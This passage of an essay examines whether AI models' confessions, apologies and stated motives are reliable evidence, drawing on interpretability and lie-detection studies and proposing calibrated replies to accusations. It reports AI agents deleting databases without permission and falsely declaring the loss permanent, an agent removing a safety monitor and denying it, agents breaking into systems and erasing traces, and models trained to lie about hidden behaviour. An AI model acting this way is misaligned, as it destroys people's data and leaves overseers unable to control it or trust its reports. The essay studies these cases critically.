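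Another of Anthropic's experiments is more relevant to blame. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If they had also added the concept of bread to its earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes gave a reason for using it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as a real report of intention should. But the researchers had planted that state, and the model had made up the reason. A model might be able to tell that an act was its own and still be quite wrong about why it did it.

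In work published in December 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make self-reports more honest by training a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all its answers, not just those in which it misbehaved. The model had apparently not recognised many of the faults it failed to confess.

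This is encouraging, but it is mostly evidence about whether a model will admit breaking a rule, and much less about whether it knows its motives. The conditions also differed from those at PocketOS, where a furious owner was asking the questions and remorse was the obvious response.

A model's written reasoning may be a better source than a later explanation, because the model produces it before acting. In another 2025 study, Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but the study shows that written reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

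A model's reasoning can also reveal what it later denies. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One model secretly assumed that every user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it noted in its reasoning that the user was female, and it used the feminine forms. When the user asked it directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender but should deny this, and then it did.

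An AI judge that read the models' reasoning distinguished lies from honest answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Three methods that relied on the models' internal activity or word probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The comparison favors the judge because the researchers deliberately built models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. Even so, the result is a good reason to start with what an agent wrote before the deletion rather than what it wrote afterwards.

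A more direct approach is to test whether a stated reason makes any difference. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) does this by adding whatever the model said a rejected option lacked, then asking it to choose again. If the model switches to that option, the missing feature may have been its reason. But it may also have switched because the edit drew attention to the option, and the second choice is a new decision. Such tests can show that a stated reason makes no difference, but they can't fully prove that it was the reason for the original choice.

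### People also invent their reasons

A defender of model confessions could say that we are asking too much of models, since people are also bad at explaining their own choices. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned its position, and they cited differences that did not exist. In later experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photos, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photo. Most did not notice the switch and went on to explain why they had picked that face.

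Wu repeated this with 50 people who were choosing between answers written by AI. They missed 91% of the swaps. One participant chose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

So a technician's account of his motives isn't a direct report of what went on in his mind either, and courts are right to compare it with what he did. But these experiments mostly involve choices that people barely care about. When the swaps concerned moral or political attitudes, people noticed a third to a half of them. A technician who has resented a customer for months, and has complained about it to friends, is in a much better position to know why he deleted the customer's folder. He also still remembers the deletion at trial, and a lawyer can question him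 about it in several ways to see whether his story is consistent. An agent's explanation has no comparable history behind it unless someone has kept the agent's earlier reasoning.

### How a company's admission differs

A company cannot introspect, yet we take its admissions seriously, partly because somebody has the authority to make them. Before a company pleads guilty, its directors normally approve the plea and its lawyers check the facts, and the plea then binds the company. Under the federal rules of evidence, American courts can also use a statement against a company if it comes from someone authorised to speak on the subject, or from an employee talking about a matter within their job. The company can dispute such a statement, but it can't dismiss it as an outsider's opinion.

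Nobody had authorised Cursor's agent to admit anything on behalf of PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic after the data was recovered. Grok's sentence about a review at xAI did not commit the company to holding one.

The difference also shows in what happens next. Masad announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, and customers could check whether it did. Railway changed its system so that every deletion can be reversed for 48 hours. ChatGPT's promise to give better advice about radishes had no effect beyond that conversation.

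A deployer can give a model some of this authority. If the hosting company in the deleted-archive example lets a chatbot settle complaints, and the chatbot offers a refund, a court might well hold the company to the offer, much as the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's advice. But that authority would not make the chatbot's explanation of the deletion any more likely to be true.

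Company admissions can be unreliable too, especially about motive. Companies plead guilty to avoid a trial, and lawyers choose the wording. Railway said that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", but it could hardly have established what the agent was thinking from its own records. Still, a company that makes a false statement can be penalised for it, and is still there to correct it, as Anthropic did with its first account of the break-ins. A model loses nothing by making a false confession, and the instance that confessed will rarely still be running to correct it.

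### Which statements deserve weight

American courts have long been reluctant to convict anyone on a confession alone, and look for independent evidence to support it. The same rule makes sense for models, and it affects some parts of a confession much more than others.

Suppose the hosting company asks its agent about the deleted archive. The agent replies that it deleted the folder at 2:14 after reading the backup log, which it assumed was out of date, and that it cared more about finishing the task than about the customer.

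The agent's statements about when the deletion happened and about reading the log deserve weight, because it probably took them from its own record and anyone can check them against the server's. They are useful mainly for pointing to better evidence, so if the server's record differs, we should rely on that instead. The agent's opinion about whether someone can recover the files deserves less weight, because it is a prediction about somebody else's system. Lemkin discovered this when he, rightly, tried the rollback anyway.

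The claim that the log was out of date matters most for guilt, since it could determine whether the agent acted knowingly or carelessly. If the agent wrote the claim down before deleting the folder, it is decent evidence of what guided the agent, though the studies of hints show that something else may have been decisive. If the claim first appears after someone angrily questions the agent, it is very weak evidence.

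The remark "I did it because I didn't care" deserves almost no weight by itself as evidence of guilt. It is what a remorseful employee might say, and a user who asked for a defence instead of an apology might have received the opposite. A model's claim that it only wanted to help is equally poor evidence of innocence.

Investigators can sometimes test an agent's claim about its motive. If the agent says a recent date on the log would have made it keep the folder, they can change the date and rerun the agent from just before the deletion, as Anthropic's investigators did with the break-ins.

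## What a model should say when a user accuses it

In the deleted-archive example, the employee finds out what happened to the customer's folder and types to the agent, "You did that on purpose." The agent could deny having any agency, confess to a bad motive, or give a calibrated account, which claims only as much as the evidence supports. Its developer can influence which of these replies it gives.

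### Denial and confession

A model might deny the accusation by saying, "I'm only a tool. I can't do anything on purpose." This is partly right, since no court treats the agent as a person and nobody has shown that an agent can feel ill will. But this agent searched the disk and picked a folder as a means to an end, and experiments on current models give fair grounds for calling that a functional intention. After a denial, the employee may conclude that the folder vanished much as it would have in a disk failure, and never ask what the agent had read beforehand. A denial can also shift blame to whoever was using the tool, as happened with Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors.

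A confession might read, "Yes. I cared more about finishing than about your customer." It sounds more honest than the denial because a person would face consequences for admitting this, but the agent faces none. An explanation that a model writes in response to an angry question is also poor evidence of its motive. The confession leads the employee to believe that the agent is callous and to overlook the role of the hosting company, which let the agent delete files without asking anyone.

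Both replies make the mistake of answering a question about motive with a certainty that nobody has. A calibrated account avoids this, but it is longer and can sound as if a lawyer wrote it. Someone who has just lost a customer's records doesn't want a long discussion of machine agency, so the model's main task is to decide what to leave out.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The company organised the new edition around five values, including honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does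 and is uncertain about.

Some of the more specific rules in OpenAI's Model Spec apply directly to accusations. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article, compares the new edition with the one from August. The model must separate what a user said from what it inferred, and it must not give an unsupported account of what it has stored, deleted or forgotten. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real even when someone has described the task as a simulation. Under that rule, being told that a task was only a test would not excuse a model that had damaged a real system.

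An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more detail. It tells the model to be forthright about its actions, especially surprising or consequential ones, and counts withholding important information as a kind of lying. After a significant error, the model should try to acknowledge it immediately, then correct course or ask for guidance. The model should make no confident claim about whether it is conscious, and OpenAI marks a flat "No, I am not conscious" as a violation, just like a flat yes. Yet the same edition calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", so a model that calls itself a tool is repeating its developer's description, though "only a tool" claims more than that description does.

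A rule that a model must be truthful about what it does gives little help with explaining why it did it. The closest guidance in the 2025 edition is an example in which a user asks why Acme, a fictional company, wants to buy another firm. OpenAI approves of an answer that cites reports, offers possible reasons and notes that nobody has confirmed them. It rejects an answer that states the motive as fact and one that only says the matter is speculation. A model could answer questions about its own motives in the same way.

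The 2026 revision may have obscured the older edition's useful distinction between misaligned goals and errors in carrying out a task. In the older edition's example of a misaligned goal, which is close to the archive case, a user asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new edition groups both problems under failures originating with GPT, and he argues for keeping them apart. He has a good point, because a user who says "on purpose" is asking which of the two it was.

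Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, as an attempt to describe a virtuous character. The constitution asks Claude to own its mistakes and care about their consequences without punishing itself. That rules out "I'm only a tool", but it counts against the grovelling style of the PocketOS confession too. The constitution also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, a rule quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

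Anthropic distinguishes "performative assertions" from sincere ones. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives the examples of playing devil's advocate or another character. The apology that a user told Grok to write would also be performative. Writing it was not a lie, but the newspapers that printed it as xAI's regret mistook it for a sincere statement.

Neither company claims to know what its models are. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as unsure whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Anthropic also says it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. This may be a sensible way to train a model, but it makes Claude's moral language about itself partly Anthropic's choice, and so weak evidence of what Claude is.

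Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Whether a model can apologise

Users who accuse a model often want an apology, and models apologize readily. In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers P.D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz argue that these are not real apologies.

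They begin with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the weightiest kind of apology, which has twelve typical features. For example, the person apologising gets the facts right, is responsible for the wrong, names the principle that made it wrong, commits to reform, and feels something like sorrow or guilt. A recorded message regretting the wait on a bank's phone line has hardly any of these features. A chatbot's apology is longer, but they think it has hardly any of them either. Smith meant his list as an ideal, though, so this shows only that chatbots can't make the best apologies.

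The next argument is that apologising is an act, not just a description. An umpire changes the game by calling a player out, but a spectator who shouts the same word does not. Likewise, an apology needs a speaker with the right standing. The speaker must also have beliefs about itself, and a model that has learned to write "I" from other people's sentences doesn't get such beliefs by repeating those sentences.

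Some argue that pretending a chatbot has apologised is less useful than pretending it asserts things. The second pretence directs us to facts we can check, just as a friend who tells you to look above Orion's belt uses a fiction about a Greek hunter to point out a patch of sky. The first mostly directs us to an imaginary character who is sorry.

The last argument is that an apology repairs a relationship, which requires someone who can recognise the other person and deliberately change. Many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot does better next time, it isn't because of a change of heart expressed in its apology. And because chatbots apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not they did anything wrong, Magnus and colleagues conclude that chatbot apologies are at most rote.

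According to the argument about self-belief, a model might have other beliefs but has none about itself. Even this claim may be too strong. A model that learned to write "I" from other people could also keep track of its own acts, and Anthropic's experiment with out-of-place words suggests that models sometimes can. The argument about repair is stronger because it would hold even if models had rich inner lives, so long as the instance that apologised had no influence on what later instances did.

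But a defender of model apologies can also appeal to repair. Suppose an agent notices that it has charged a customer twice, tells her so, refunds the second charge and flags the fault that caused it. Nothing about this is insincere, since the acknowledgement is true, the error prompted it, and the correction follows from it. Most people who get such a message from a bank don't wonder whether anyone there felt remorse. On Björnsson and Hess's approach to companies, serving the function of an apology would count for a good deal, whatever the agent felt.

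Magnus and colleagues concede that a better chatbot's apologies could be informative if it apologised more for graver mistakes, refused to apologise when it had made none, and gave credible signs that it would avoid repeating its errors. They still wouldn't call this taking responsibility. The remaining disagreement is partly about wording, and a model can avoid that dispute by acknowledging the error and repairing it without describing any feelings. A brief "I'm sorry" does no harm when it comes with specific facts, but a model that says "I feel terrible about this" is asking the user to believe something that nobody can check.

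The customer who lost the archive may reasonably want more than that. The hosting company can provide it, because somebody there has the authority to apologise, pay and promise a change.

### A calibrated answer about the archive

Suppose the agent still has its full record when the employee accuses it. It listed several large folders, opened the backup log at 2:12, and deleted one of the folders at 2:14. The log showed no other copy of that folder. The agent wrote nothing about the log before deleting the folder.

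The account should start with what the agent did, in the active voice. "The folder was deleted" is true, but it leaves out who deleted it, which is what the employee is asking.

The agent should then describe its instructions and the evidence it had, including what looks bad for it. If it mentioned its permission to delete files but left out the log, it would mislead the employee even though every sentence was accurate.

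The model should next explain the limits of the record. The log was open two minutes before the deletion, but nothing shows whether it affected the choice. The agent could have disregarded the warning or failed to connect it with the folder, and these would involve different degrees of guilt.

If the agent offers a motive at all, it should say that the motive is a reconstruction. "The folder was the largest, so that is probably why I picked it" is a fair inference, which the employee could also have drawn. Without "probably", the sentence would look like a report of something the agent remembered.

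The agent usually doesn't need to mention the open questions about its mind. The employee asked whether the deletion was deliberate, and a paragraph on machine consciousness would look like an attempt to change the subject. OpenAI told its models in 2025 not to raise the topic unprompted, which seems right here. If the employee presses the point, the agent can say in one sentence that people disagree about whether a system like it can intend harm as a person can.

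Finally, the agent should say who can put things right. In this case that should come first, because new data could overwrite the deleted files. A reply along these lines would do:

> Could you stop anything that writes to that disk? The folder may still be recoverable. I chose that folder and deleted it at 2:14 to free space for the server, though you hadn't told me to. Two minutes earlier I had opened the backup log, which showed no other copy, and I should have asked you before going ahead. I wrote nothing about the log before I acted, so I can't tell whether I disregarded it or missed what it meant. I see nothing in the record to suggest I was trying to harm the customer. Someone at the company needs to tell them what happened and decide whether I should be able to delete files without approval.

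"I chose" is accurate because the agent selected one of several folders for a purpose, and "I decided" would be accurate for the same reason. Neither would be accurate if a clean-up script had removed the folder while the agent was doing something else. "I should have stopped" applies a standard of conduct, so it is true whatever was going on inside the agent. The reply uses "may" about recovering the folder because the agents at Replit and PocketOS both wrongly declared their deletions permanent.

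The reply also avoids "I didn't mean to", a modest-sounding claim about motive that has no better support than a confession would. "I see nothing in the record to suggest" shows the employee what the claim is based on, and she can check the record herself.

It would be false for the agent to say "I wanted to hurt the customer", because that would mean the loss was its aim, and everything in the record suggests its aim was to free disk space. But if it had written, before deleting anything, that the customer complained too much and deserved to lose the folder, an honest reply would have to quote that sentence and not soften it.

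### Three other accusations

A user asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Mondays, and the chatbot says yes. The user travels across the city, finds the doors locked, and writes, "You lied to me."

> I told you the museum was open on Mondays, and that was wrong. I stated it as fact without checking, and I should have checked or told you I wasn't sure. I can't find anything in this conversation to suggest that I had the right hours and gave you different ones, which would have been a lie. I've now checked the museum's website, and the museum is open Tuesday to Sunday.

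A lie is a falsehood told deliberately, so the chatbot admits in its reply that what it said was false and explains what would be evidence of a lie. If it had looked up the correct hours earlier in the conversation, that would be such evidence, and the reply would have to be different. The chatbot can say it looked at the website only if it did.

A model that can be instructed to mislead users shouldn't add "I would never lie to you". In the 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI let businesses that build on its models override the honesty rule with explicit instructions. In its example, a business tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves when Fred tells a user that it isn't sure, though it warns that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies.

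The next accusation is harder to answer because the model has no record to check. A woman writes, "Yesterday you told my father to stop taking his heart tablets."

> If he has stopped taking them, please call his doctor or a pharmacist now and ask what he should do. I can't see that conversation, so I can't confirm or explain what it said. If this service told him to stop without speaking to his doctor, that was dangerous advice. The conversation may still be in his chat history, and if you paste it here, I'll go through it with you. You can also report it to the company, which may be able to check its records.

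The reply neither apologises for the advice nor denies giving it. An apology would confirm something the model can't know, and "I would never say that" would accuse the woman of lying without evidence. "I can't see" is safer than "that conversation has been deleted" or "I don't remember", since either of those would describe what happened to the data, which the model doesn't know. According to 日本時事新聞, the 2026 Spec rules out this sort of unsupported account. "This service" avoids claiming that the instance now replying gave the advice.

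The same caution can apply within a single conversation. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts some of it out, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A model could therefore tell a user "You never told me that" sincerely and still be wrong.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a large storage plan sold by the company that made the chatbot. The user replies, "You're manipulating me so your company makes more money."

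> The company that trained me does earn more if you buy the larger plan, so your suspicion is reasonable. I see no instructions to promote it, but I can't examine how my training affects what I recommend, so I can't rule out a bias. You told me you have 40 gigabytes of files, and the smaller plan holds 100, so I should have recommended that one. You could also compare prices with another provider.

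This reply distinguishes the company's purposes from the model's. A company that wants its products to sell can train a model in ways that serve that aim without the model planning to exploit this user. Calling the behavior "bias" rather than "manipulating" avoids suggesting such a plan. If the company had deliberately trained the model to oversell, the user would be right to feel manipulated, and the company would be to blame.

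OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its overview also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the document's goals, but OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that such goals are not instructions to the model. This offers some reassurance about what OpenAI tells its models to do, but less about what they learn, because a model could pick up a habit of favouring its maker without being told to.

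The sentence about instructions is the weakest part of the reply, even when it is true. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI ranked lying as better than revealing confidential information, though worse than refusing to answer. A user who knows this can't put much trust in a chatbot's statement that it has no secret sales target. The user doesn't have to trust the chatbot to accept the numbers, because forty gigabytes fit into a hundred whatever its motives are. If the chatbot did have confidential instructions to promote the plan, the honest course would be to refuse to discuss them, without claiming that it had none.

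### Whether "I chose" protects the company

Someone who believes that only humans can be blamed might object to these replies because a model that writes "I chose" presents itself as the culprit, which is convenient for a company that wants to avoid attention. Air Canada tried to shift blame to its chatbot even though the chatbot had not claimed responsibility, and Joo's experiment suggests that some of the public would accept such an argument.

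An agent's admission can draw blame away from the company, so the agent should also explain the company's part. In the archive reply, the agent tells the employee that it could delete files without approval and that the company has to decide whether this should continue. An agent that writes "I chose the wrong folder" doesn't release the company from responsibility, just as a human worker who admits the same thing doesn't release her employer. Wording the account in the passive voice protects the company just as well, because if the account never mentions a choice, nobody can ask why the agent had the power to make it.

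A more troubling version of the objection is that the deployer writes the agent's instructions. The hosting company could tell its agent to accept fault warmly and never mention permissions. Each reply would then be true but incomplete, and would mislead readers. The model can't prevent this by changing its wording, so the company has good reason to give the customer the server's records along with the agent's account.

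The model shouldn't overcorrect by saying that the company was negligent. It knows that nobody had to approve the deletion, but not whether the company had a reason for not requiring approval or had considered the risk.

### Whether caution hides a system that plans

Others will think the replies concede too little, and that "I can't tell you whether I disregarded it" is just a politer form of denial. If one of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had told an investigator "I only predict text", the answer would have been misleading about what mattered most, that the agent would look for another way in if someone closed the first. People who have to contain such a system need to know what it was trying to do.

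This is a strong objection to "I'm only a tool", so a calibrated account should use ordinary verbs of planning wherever the behaviour supports them. An agent that searched for a password, used it and then erased the traces should say so, and say that it tried to hide what it did. An investigator can use that account without settling whether the agent is conscious.

The objection has less force against "I can't tell you whether I disregarded it" when the record doesn't settle the question. But a developer could easily make that answer uninformative by training a model to give it every time, since it is calibrated only if the model would answer differently when the record is clear. An agent that wrote "the log shows this is the only copy, deleting anyway" and later claimed it couldn't tell whether it had disregarded the log would be giving a false account, however humble it sounded.

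The word "knew" is still difficult, because a critic of mental language would object to "I knew it was the only copy", and someone impressed by how well agents plan would object to leaving it out. The archive reply uses neither "knew" nor "didn't know". It gives the facts a court would need to argue about whether the agent knew, including that the agent opened the log, when it did so and what was in it.
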